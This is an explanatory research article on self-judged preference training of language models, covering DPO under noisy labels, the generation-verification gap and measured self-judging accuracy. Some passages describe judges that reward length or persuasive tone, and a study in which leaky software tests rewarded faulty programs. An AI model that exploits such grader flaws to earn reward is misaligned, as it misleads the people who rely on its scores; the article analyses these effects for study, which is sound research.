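# Self-judged preference training in language models: when labelling errors cancel the gains

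## How a model trains on its own comparisons

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. A judge reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model to write more answers like the preferred one. The judges were originally people, whose time is expensive. In self-judged preference training, the model writes the answers, grades or compares them itself, and is then trained on those judgments.

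Training a model on its own comparisons saves most of the human labelling, but the results depend on how well the model judges. If it judges its own work badly, training on those judgements may improve it less than accurate ones would, leave it unchanged, or make it worse. Researchers have recorded all three outcomes. Which one occurs depends partly on how many judgements are wrong, and also on whether the errors have something in common.

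### One round of the loop

In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) ran a small, easy-to-follow version of the method. They started with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, and gave it long sums and school maths problems.

1. The model answers each prompt several times. Sampling involves some randomness, so the answers differ. Hiss and colleagues drew eight per question.
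2. A judging prompt presents the same model with two of its answers and asks for the better one. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and each pair goes to the judge once. An answer's score is the share of its seven comparisons that it won.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. If all eight scores are equal, the question drops out.
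4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these pairs. It raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.
5. The new model writes and judges the next batch of answers.

Steps 1 to 4 make up one round. Many studies run two or three, in the hope that a better model will also be a better judge. But Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *CREAM* that a judge's bias can instead build up from round to round, because each set of labels shapes the model that produces the next set.

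Only the prompts come from outside this loop. Any gain therefore depends on the generation-verification gap, which is how much filtering or reweighting the answers by the judge's verdicts improves their average quality.

### What DPO does with a right label and a wrong one

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method as a way to train on preferences without first building a separate reward model. Training minimises the last of these three quantities, the loss, which is built from the other two:

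$$\rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad m=\beta\,\bigl(\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)\bigr),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log\sigma(m)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, answers $x$ with $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a fixed copy usually taken at the start of training. The ratio $\rho(y)$ therefore measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the margin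 $m$ grows.

Hiss and colleagues use the sum 381 − 706 − 602 + 383 as an example. Suppose answer A reaches the correct result, −544, while answer B makes an error in one subtraction and ends at −540. The judge correctly labels A as chosen. Before the first update, the model and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.693. The update raises the probability of A and lowers that of B. If training eventually doubles A's original probability and halves B's, then with $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, the margin is about 0.139 and the loss drops to 0.626.

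If the label is reversed, the starting loss is again 0.693 and the first update is mirrored, so B goes up and A goes down by the same rule. The formula does not depend on whether the label is true. Wang and colleagues make this explicit by writing the loss with a labelling function, which returns 1 if the first answer is better and 0 if the second is. A person, an external judge (a different, usually stronger, model) or the model itself can supply that function without changing the rest of the formula.

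The loss also weights pairs in a way that hurts a model with a bad judge. The size of each update is proportional to σ of the negative margin, so pairs count for more when the model's current order disagrees with the label. With clean labels, this concentrates training on what the model has yet to learn, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting can make the model degenerate. In the earlier example, the model has already made A twice as likely and B half as likely. A correct label on that pair now has a weight of 0.465 and a reversed label has 0.535, so the error has a slightly larger effect because the model has started to learn the correct order.

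If the same pair appeared at the start of training once with the right label and once with the wrong one, the two updates would cancel exactly. In a real run, the right and wrong labels are on different prompts, so they offset each other only to the extent that what the model learns from one prompt carries over to another.

### Three kinds of self-label

Hiss and colleagues prompted the model to compare two answers and pick the better one. A model can also be prompted to grade each answer separately, and the answers with the highest and lowest grades then form the preference pair. Wang and colleagues used the model's own probabilities instead of a judging prompt. They ranked each answer by how much more probable it was under the current model than under the reference model, because models of around 7 billion parameters judged answers poorly when prompted.

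Papers often cite work on all three together as evidence about "self-rewarding" models, partly because of the terminology. For example, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the term "LLM-as-a-Judge Self-Reward" for the plain log-probability of an answer, which involves no judging prompt.

The errors probably differ. A ranking by Wang and colleagues' probability ratio always matches the order that the model's own training already implies, so it can never correct that order, whereas a prompted verdict could. But irrelevant features can sway prompted verdicts. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested language models as judges by adding distracting features to answers, which a judge may like even though they don't improve the answer. Comparisons flipped in about 35% of cases and absolute scores in 9%.

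The most direct evidence comes from *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025). They trained Mistral-7B on its own prompted scores for three rounds and checked after each round whether the scores and the probability-based ranking picked the same winner. The two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as they would by chance. This doesn't show which method is wrong, but if each pair has one better answer, one of the two is wrong whenever they disagree. Their label error rates (the share of pairs labelled the wrong way round) therefore add up to at least about 50%, so at least one method mislabelled roughly a quarter of the pairs or more. A finding about one kind of self-label is therefore weak evidence about another until someone has tested both.

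### The original study

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University, made the method widely known. They argued that human preferences might limit models to human-level performance, while a model that improved as a judge could keep supplying itself with better labels.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" used Llama 2 70B, a large model for its time, and prompted it to score its own answers. The judging prompt awarded up to five points, one each for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt, and each answer's score was the average of three judgments. The paper reports three iterations, but the first was ordinary fine-tuning on seed data, so the main results cover two self-judged rounds, with 3,964 and 6,942 preference pairs.

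GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. The model's win rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred its answer, rose from 9.94% after the seed fine-tuning to 15.38% after one self-judged round and 20.44% after two. A third round raised it by less, to 22.97%. The gains did not extend to mathematics and logical reasoning. The average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters over the first two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the win rates.

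Before it began judging its own answers, the model had learned from 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The researchers kept a judging example only if its scores agreed with human rankings. These examples raised the model's agreement with people on pairs of answers from 65.1% to 78.7%, so by that measure its label error rate was about 21% at the start of the first self-judged round. People wrote the test answers, so the model's accuracy on its own answers could have been different. Without the judging examples, the scores bunched at 4 out of 5, few usable pairs remained, and the later models performed far worse. The researchers also used another company's model, Claude 2, to help choose when to stop training. Later attempts with smaller models have had much more mixed results.

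### Random and systematic error

Labels with a 21% error rate can contain different kinds of error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for researchers who label texts with models, distinguishes between errors that vary unpredictably across items and errors that deviate in a consistent direction. The same distinction applies to preference pairs.

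A random error is a wrong label unrelated to the content of the answers. Over many pairs, random errors favour no particular feature, while the correct labels still favour good answers. If one label in four is wrong in this way, the model gets three correct updates for each wrong one, and at the start of training the average update is about half as large as it would be with clean labels. The average update still moves the model towards better answers, and more data can partly make up for its smaller size.

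Systematic errors repeatedly favour some feature, such as length or a convincing tone. If a judge picks the longer answer whenever it is unsure, its mistakes push in the same direction, and the model learns to write longer answers. Training on more data reinforces this habit. Averaging several scores from the same judge, as Yuan and colleagues did, doesn't help much either, because it reduces random variation in the scores but not the bias.

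### Smaller gain, no gain, loss

Hiss and colleagues' results on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, include all three outcomes. They trained the same model on labels from three sources: an external judge (Qwen3-30B), the model itself, and a random number generator. They used two training methods, DPO, which learns from only the best and worst answers, and another that fits the whole ranking of eight answers while imitating the top one. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly on a single attempt.

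| Source of labels | DPO | Whole-ranking method |
|---|---|---|
| External judge | 75.5 | 70.3 |
| Self-judging | 69.3 | 55.4 |
| Random labels | 67.7 | 64.6 |

The base model, from which training started, scored 67.8. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers, without any preferences, reached 68.1.

With DPO, self-judging produced a gain of 1.5 points, compared with 7.7 from the external judge's labels and none from random labels. With the whole-ranking method, self-judging lowered the score by more than 12 points. Random labels lowered it by only about 3, so most of the damage came from the self-judge's rankings. Those rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with the external judge's, which is consistent with systematic error. Error here means disagreement with a stronger model about which solutions are better, since every training answer was correct.

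The same verdicts helped a little under DPO but did a lot of harm when the model was trained to fit the whole ranking. Hiss and colleagues suggest that DPO's tie to the reference model limited the damage, and that fitting the whole ranking amplified the bias. The value of $\beta$ also matters. On the sums, DPO with self-judged pairs from easier problems cut accuracy from 10.6% to 5.1% when $\beta$ was 0.1, and raised it to 13.6% when $\beta$ was 5. A drop in accuracy therefore does not by itself prove that the verdicts contain systematic error.

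Whether a result counts as a gain also depends on what it is compared with. When the training sums were as long as the test sums, self-judged DPO raised accuracy from 10.6% to 14.0%, but ordinary fine-tuning on the model's correct answers reached 19.4%. Comparison with the base model shows whether training helped at all. Comparison with fine-tuning on the same data shows whether the preferences added anything to imitation, and comparison with random labels shows whether the verdicts carried any information.

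Cancellation means that label errors offset what the model learned from correct labels, leaving a net gain near zero over a stated comparison model. A near-zero gain alone does not show that this happened. When Hiss and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with an instruction-tuned version of the model, self-judged DPO moved accuracy from 84.3% to 84.1%. Training on the external judge's labels reached only 84.4%, so there was hardly any gain for label errors to cancel.

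## What theory says about wrong labels and self-supplied labels

Random errors are easier to analyse. Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B, and a sound judge prefers A with probability P. P is rarely exactly 0 or 1, because competent people disagree about many answers. Suppose also that each label has a probability e of being reversed, regardless of what the answers contain.

A can end up labelled as chosen in two ways. Either the judge prefers A and the label survives, which has probability P(1 − e), or the judge prefers B and the label flips, which has probability (1 − P)e. The sum is P′, the probability that the training data show A as chosen:

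$$P' = P(1-e)+(1-P)e = P+e(1-2P),\qquad P'-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(P-\tfrac12\right)$$

Flipped labels move every preference probability towards one half, multiplying its distance from one half by 1 − 2e. If P is 0.9 and e is 0.4, then P′ is 0.58, so the distance falls from 0.4 to 0.08. An error rate of 0.4 is pessimistic, but *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of 20% to 40% for preference data labelled by people or by models.

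### What DPO learns from flipped labels

Liang and colleagues prove that DPO learns P′ instead of P. For a single pair, the average loss over many noisy labels is −P′ log p − (1 − P′) log(1 − p), where p = σ(m) is the probability of preferring A implied by the model's margin m. This loss is lowest at p = P′, so a model with enough data and flexibility to fit each pair reaches p = P′. In the example, its margin in favour of A settles at 0.32, instead of the 2.20 it would reach with clean labels.

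For this reason, Liang and colleagues call DPO "not noise-tolerant". That fairly describes the margin, but in this theory the model still prefers A to B whenever the error rate e is below 0.5. Random flips cancel that preference at exactly 0.5 and reverse it above that. A model that ends up clearly worse than it began therefore needs another explanation, such as errors that depend on the answers or a fault in the training step. Random flips can still hide a gain, because a finite set of pairs may be too small to reveal the weakened preference.

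A loss of 1 − p for each pair, where p is now the model's probability for the labelled winner, avoids the shrinkage. The best model then prefers A with certainty whenever P is above one half, and a flip rate below 50% does not change that. However, this loss treats slight and strong preferences the same. Liang and colleagues combine it with the DPO loss, then discard the pairs with the highest loss as probably mislabelled.

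The ordinary DPO loss is a poor guide to which pairs to discard. Suppose 30% of the labels in a dataset are flipped, and a sound judge would prefer the better answer 60% of the time in each of two pairs, one labelled correctly and one incorrectly. The incorrectly labelled pair is guaranteed to have the higher loss only once the model's preference probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values. Filtering has to happen well before then to be useful.

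### How many more pairs random errors cost

If e is known, a corrected loss can remove the shrinkage on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract a multiple of the loss that the opposite label would have produced. Write L for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and L̄ for the loss on the same pair with the label reversed. Their loss is

$$\hat L=\frac{(1-e)\,L-e\,\bar L}{1-2e}$$

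At e = 0.4 this is 3L − 2L̄. Suppose the true label gives a loss of 0.6 and its reverse a loss of 0.8. In 60% of cases the data have the true label, and the corrected loss is 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8, or 0.2. In the other 40% it is 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6, or 1.2. The average is 0.6, the same as the loss with the true label.

The correction also changes the size of each update. In the earlier example, where the model had already begun to learn the right order, DPO gave a correct label a weight of 0.465 and a reversed one 0.535. With 40% flips, the average push towards the better answer is 0.6 × 0.465 − 0.4 × 0.535 = 0.065. The corrected loss adds e/(1 − 2e), which is 2 here, to every weight. The average push becomes 0.6 × 2.465 − 0.4 × 2.535 = 0.465, the same as with a clean label. But wrong labels also get larger weights, so individual updates are noisier and averaging out the noise takes more data.

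Chowdhury and colleagues put a bound on the cost. In the simplest version of their result, the trained model's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

$$\frac{C}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where n is the number of preference pairs, d is the number of adjustable parameters and C collects everything that depends on neither n nor e. To keep this quantity fixed as e rises, n must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)².

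| Label error rate e | Remaining signal, 1 − 2e | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 times |

The number of pairs needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches one half. Reducing the error rate from 40% to 30% cuts that number by three quarters. Yuan and colleagues' model had a 21% error rate when it began to judge its own answers. By the formula, training at that rate takes about three times as many pairs as training on error-free labels, provided the errors were random.

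These multiples are ratios of two upper bounds, so they show how the effect of wrong labels scales but don't predict the result of any particular run. They also apply only to the corrected loss. Ordinary DPO has no such guarantee on noisy labels, because more data only brings it closer to P′.

The proof also requires that the starting model's answers cover the relevant range of possible answers, and that the probabilities follow a simple form in which only the weights on a fixed set of features can change. For a full neural network, Chowdhury and colleagues obtain a weaker bound that does not fall to zero no matter how much data is added. The trainer must also know e. Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by trial and error on held-out data, but a trainer cannot tell from a self-judging model's verdicts how often they are wrong.

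### When the errors depend on the answers

The most important assumption is that label flips don't depend on what the answers contain. Some visible biases satisfy it. For example, a judge that favours the answer shown first will err more often when the better answer comes second. But if the order is random, this bias is unrelated to the answers' content, and over many pairs it acts like random flipping.

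A judge that prefers longer answers makes systematic errors rather than random ones. Suppose it errs on 10% of ordinary pairs but on 90% of those in which the worse answer is much longer, and that such pairs are a fifth of the data. The overall error rate is 26%. If the errors were random, nearly half the signal would remain, and about four times as many pairs would make up for the loss.

But the derivation at the start of this section holds separately for each kind of pair. On the pairs with a long, bad answer, e is 0.9 and 1 − 2e is −0.8. If a sound judge would prefer the better answer with probability 0.9, that answer is labelled as chosen only 18% of the time. The model learns the wrong preference, and with more data it learns that preference more precisely.

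The corrected loss makes this worse. With e set to the overall rate of 0.26, it corrects for a shrinkage that did not occur and moves the target for these pairs from 0.18 to about −0.17. Because a probability cannot be negative, the loss keeps falling as the model's preference for the better answer goes to zero. An average error rate is therefore not enough to tell whether training will help. This judge is quite good on the ordinary pairs, and whether the model improves overall depends on how often its own answers resemble the bad cases.

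### The generation-verification gap

When a model supplies its own labels, the judge and the answers come from the same place, and it helps to measure the judge by what its verdicts do to those answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, do this with the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average true quality of the answers that model f writes. The judge gives each answer a weight, and the weights define a new mixture of the same answers, f̃, in which highly weighted ones are more common. A simple filter gives accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected answers 0. Then

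$$\text{gap}=J(\tilde f)-J(f),\qquad J(f_{\text{new}})-J(f)\;\ge\;\text{gap}-\varepsilon$$

Here f_new is the model after training, and the update error ε limits how far its average quality can differ from that of f̃, the mixture it was meant to imitate. The inequality follows because the average quality of f_new can then be at most ε below that of f̃.

Suppose a model answers a question 1,000 times and half the answers are correct. The judge accepts 60% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones, so 300 correct and 250 wrong answers pass. Of the 550 accepted answers, about 54.5% are correct, and the gap is 4.5 percentage points. In general, if a share a of the answers is correct, and the judge accepts a share r of the correct ones and a share w of the wrong ones, then

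$$\text{gap}=\frac{a(1-a)(r-w)}{ar+(1-a)w}$$

The sign of the gap depends only on r − w, the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its rate for wrong ones. If the judge accepts 50% of both, the gap is zero. If it accepts 50% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, accuracy drops from 50% before filtering to 45.5% among the accepted answers.

Error in the update can cancel a positive gap. With a gap of 4.5 points and an update error of up to 4.5 points, the inequality guarantees only that the new model will be no worse. With an update error of up to 6 points, accuracy could be anywhere between about 48.5% and 60.5%, so the new model may still improve but could also be worse.

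Suppose this judge sees one correct and one wrong answer, and its two verdicts are independent. It accepts only the correct answer 30% of the time and only the wrong one 20% of the time. In the remaining half of cases, it gives both the same verdict. Among the pairs it does separate, 40% therefore carry the wrong label. This judge's 10-point gap in acceptance rates thus corresponds to a flip rate of e = 0.4, which requires 25 times as much data.

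The size of the gap depends on the model as well as the judge. The same acceptance rates would add only 1.5 points if 90% of the answers were already correct, and 1.8 points if 10% were. If every answer to a prompt were equally good, no judge could create a gap on that prompt. For this reason, Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the largest improvement possible on that prompt.

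Their condition for a positive gap is that the weights correlate positively with true quality on every prompt, and it applies to graded scores as well as accept-or-reject verdicts. A judge with a consistently negative correlation still provides information, so a trainer could use a small set of answers of known quality to discover the problem and reverse the weights. Without outside labels, the loop provides no way to detect the problem.

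The inequality is simple arithmetic and does not establish whether r exceeds w for a real model. Song and colleagues found gaps at or below zero for the smallest models they tested, with nearly every way of prompting the judge. They also warn against inferring the gap from training results. Even if the judge contributed nothing, a fine-tuned model may score higher because it has learned the answer format that a benchmark expects or because its answers have changed in length.

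### The same acceptance rates over a long run

The inequality covers one round. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow a judge's acceptance rates through a whole training run. They study GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt, scores each one, and makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. If b is the share of wrong answers, their model of training is

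$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{r-w}{s}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the scores. Everything on the right except r − w is positive, so the sign of that difference decides the outcome. When r exceeds w, wrong answers die out, and when w exceeds r, they take over. When the two are equal, the model has no systematic direction to move in. Tests on Python tasks with artificial errors put the turning point where the theory does.

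As long as r exceeds w, errors in this model change how long learning takes but not the final accuracy. In DPO, flipped labels do move the endpoint, from 0.9 to 0.58, because DPO fits the label frequencies on each pair and stops once it matches them. In the main analysis by Rad and colleagues, the model isn't tied to a reference model and every step scores fresh answers, so even a small advantage for correct answers keeps compounding.

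The result has two limits that matter for self-judging. If the model never writes a correct answer to a prompt, there is no advantage to compound. The acceptance rates may also drift as the model and judge change together, in which case the sign of r − w gives only the current direction. In a self-judging run, r could start above w and later fall below it.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports an experiment with naturally occurring errors, from software tests that let some faulty programs pass. The tests still favoured correct programs, so the theory predicts that faulty ones should not spread. This held in three settings, though the share of faulty programs shrank in only one and stayed flat in the other two. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to real bugs. The undeserved reward was also concentrated on certain tasks, so an acceptable average hid cases where the signal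 was bad, as it did with the judge that favoured length.

### Using the model's own confidence as the judge

Filtering cannot add information that the model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that training on self-supplied labels can still help by making existing knowledge easier to retrieve. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer may be extremely hard. Training can move probability onto that answer, a process they call sharpening, so that ordinary sampling finds it.

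Their main analysis uses the log-probability of an answer under the base model as the reward. With the usual penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model, the ideal trained model's probabilities are the base model's raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled to sum to 1. If the base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the new probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31 with β = 1, and about 0.99 and 0.01 with β = 0.1. This improves the model if the likelier answer is correct, but if the other answer is correct, training makes it less likely and, with β = 0.1, nearly eliminates it.

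Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the most likely answer is a useful one, and they give some evidence for this. On competition mathematics problems, Phi-3.5-mini's correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. This makes sharpening reasonable on average for such problems, but it is weak evidence about any single prompt or about tasks where common mistakes are also the most fluent answers.

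### What the proof about repeated rounds establishes

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends this analysis from one round to many. Its authors present it as an explanation of why self-rewarding models overcome a poor start. The central quantity is

$$\kappa_0=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*\mid x)}\right]$$

where π₀ is the base model and y₀* is its likeliest answer to prompt x. A model that gives its favourite answer a probability of one half on every prompt has a κ₀ of 2. Long answers push the number up quickly. If even the favourite answer consists of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about 0.000027 and κ₀ is about 38,000.

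The lower bound concerns a single round with n samples. Training fails on a prompt if the new model gives its likeliest answer a probability of one half or less. For some hard set of problems, whatever the training algorithm, the share of failures is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from. A base model with a κ₀ 100 times as large has a bound 10 times as high. When κ₀ log|Π| is comparable to n, one round cannot work reliably on those problems. This is a worst case, built from answers that are deliberately hard to tell apart, so it does not forecast the failure rate of an ordinary run.

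After T rounds with n samples each, the upper bound on the share of prompts where the model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\right)$$

Here c is the lowest probability that any model in the run gives to its most likely answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The base model's κ₀ appears only in the second term, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the influence of a weak base model fades too. If nc is 100, each extra round divides that term by about 3.3.

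The fading of the second term matters less than it appears to. Because c is defined over the base model as well as the later ones, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The second term is therefore no larger than the first even after one round, and removing it completely can at most halve the bound. A base model with little confidence also forces c to be small, which makes the first term large, and that term remains however long training continues. Since c also covers models that training has yet to produce, the theorem assumes that none of them will have too little confidence in its most likely response, which is part of what one would want it to prove.

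A larger problem is that the theorem defines success without reference to correctness. The reward is the model's own log-probability, and the model succeeds by concentrating probability on its own most likely answer. A model that replied to every prompt with the same sentence would meet this standard perfectly.

That example also contradicts the lower bound as worded, since an algorithm could output such a model without looking at any data. The proof in the appendix uses a stricter test, in which the new model must concentrate on the base model's most probable answer. The proof of the upper bound likewise shows that each new model concentrates on the previous model's most probable answer. An answer with more than half the probability is also the new model's most probable answer, so a run that succeeds in this sense mostly keeps the same most probable answers it started with.

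The effect of sharpening on accuracy depends on how often the model's favourite answers are correct. Suppose a model gives its favourite a probability of 0.5 on every prompt. On 60% of prompts the favourite is correct and everything else is wrong. On the other 40% the favourite is wrong, and a correct answer has a probability of 0.3. A sampled answer is correct 42% of the time, and complete sharpening, which makes the model always give its favourite, raises that to 60%. If the favourite were correct on only 30% of prompts, sharpening would lower accuracy from 36% to 30%, but both runs would be successes by the theorem's criterion.

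*Why Self-Rewarding Works* acknowledges that the early rounds do not train the model toward any external standard of preference, and that its guarantees do not extend to the full transformer models used in practice. It gives a reason to expect that repeated rounds will strengthen a model's existing preferences. Concluding that they also correct a flawed model requires the further assumption that the answers it prefers are mostly right.

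### When the favourite answer is wrong

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, make that dependence explicit for a related method, majority voting. The model answers a question many times, and each answer that agrees with the most common result earns a reward of 1. If the majority result has probability p, an ideal update with penalty β moves it to

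$$\frac{p\,\exp(1/\beta)}{p\,\exp(1/\beta)+1-p}$$

With β = 1, a result that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, though real updates cover only part of each step. He and colleagues prove that the model converges on the initial majority result if every update raises that result's probability and the result stays the majority throughout. The formula is the same whether that result is right or wrong.

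They checked the tendency by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and only its confidence grew. The top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

In a follow-up experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, then tested it on two problems it had not seen. The model had answered both incorrectly before this training and answered both correctly afterwards. Training on wrong labels can evidently improve answers to other problems, perhaps because greater decisiveness helps wherever the model already leans towards the right answer. The convergence theorem treats each prompt separately, so it cannot predict such effects. Two test problems are too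 few to show how common they are.

These convergence results do not cover a prompted judge. The analysis by He and colleagues excludes general self-rewarding methods such as that of Yuan and colleagues, and a prompted verdict may not match the model's own probabilities. The inequality from Song and colleagues does apply to a prompted judge, but using it requires the acceptance rates, which can be measured only on answers of known quality.

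## How accurately models of different sizes judge their own answers

Self-judged labels can help only if the model picks the better of its own answers more often than the worse one. Researchers have tested this by giving models questions with known solutions, having them judge their own answers, and checking those judgments against the solutions. Most of these tests involve no training, so they measure only how well the models judge.

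### What filtering adds

Song and colleagues made the broadest measurements. They used pretrained-only models from several families, partly because instruction tuning can already include self-judged training. Each model wrote 128 answers to each of about 1,300 GSM8K questions and judged every answer once.

Song and colleagues compared several judging prompts. In multiple-choice verification, an answer's score is the probability the model gives to the verdict "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In scoring, the model writes a short justification and then a mark from 1 to 10. They then discarded the low-scoring answers and measured how much this raised accuracy, which is the generation-verification gap. In the table, the multiple-choice filter keeps about the top fifth of answers to each question, and the scoring filter keeps those marked 8 or higher. The gaps are in percentage points, and the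 relative gap is a percentage of the largest possible improvement.

| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, scoring | Relative gap, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 32.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9 | −5.6 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
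| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.3 | −2.0 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 14.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 12.2 |

Filtering helps most of these models slightly. Multiple choice often helps more than scoring, but it is less reliable. For Qwen-1.5 14B, multiple choice lowers accuracy by 5.6 points, while scoring raises it by 1.7. A model's judging ability therefore depends on the prompt, which can even determine whether filtering raises or lowers accuracy.

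Song and colleagues report gaps at or below zero for small models including Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. Their detailed results support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, where six of the eight filters lowered accuracy. Seven of the eight raised it for Qwen-2 0.5B, and none lowered it for Llama-2 7B. But whenever these last two models had to score or compare answers in writing, the gain was less than one point, so their written verdicts were close to uninformative rather than reliably wrong.

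The relative gap rises with pretraining compute. Song and colleagues suggest that it grows linearly with the logarithm of compute, although the Qwen-1.5 results dip at 7B. The absolute gap shows no such trend, because larger models make fewer errors for a filter to remove. Song and colleagues report the trend on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems, but tabulate gaps by size only for GSM8K. The trend also held less well for instruction-tuned models, which many self-judging experiments start from. The chat versions of Qwen-1.5 did not follow it on GSM8K, nor did the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5 models on MATH.

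When a model judges its own answers, using a larger model makes both the judge and the writer larger, and these changes have opposite effects. Song and colleagues had one model judge another's answers and measured the generation-verification gap, which is how much the answers improve when they are filtered by the judge's scores. A larger judge widened the gap, while a larger writer narrowed it because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot.

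### Picking the better of two

Preference training needs comparisons between answers, and the tournament is the closest equivalent in these experiments. Song and colleagues paired off 32 answers to a question, had the model pick a winner from each pair, and paired the winners again until one answer remained after five rounds.

The final answers were more accurate than the original ones for 18 of 21 models. The gain was 0.4 points for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, 0.3 for Qwen-2 0.5B and 1.0 for Llama-2 7B, compared with 5.7 for Llama-2 70B and 6.4 for Qwen-1.5 72B. Larger models did not always gain more, however. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point for Qwen-1.5 32B and 0.4 for Llama-3.1 70B, while Yi-1.5 9B had the largest gain, 7.8 points.

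Small gains over five rounds suggest many wrong verdicts. If a share a of the answers is correct, and the judge picks the correct answer from a mixed pair with probability q, one round raises the share of correct answers by

$$a(1-a)(2q-1)$$

Qwen-2 0.5B started at 26.2% accuracy and reached only 26.5% after five rounds. If every question were equally hard and the model picked the correct answer from 60% of mixed pairs (one correct answer and one wrong), it would have reached about 48%. Real questions vary in difficulty, and a tournament cannot help on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, so it is hard to work out how often the model actually picked the correct answer. But unless nearly all the questions were of that kind, it must have mislabelled close to half of the mixed pairs.

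Gains also tended to shrink with each round. The wrong answers that survive the early rounds are the ones the judge rates highly, so later comparisons are harder. A training set built from the answers a judge rates highest selects for the same mistakes.

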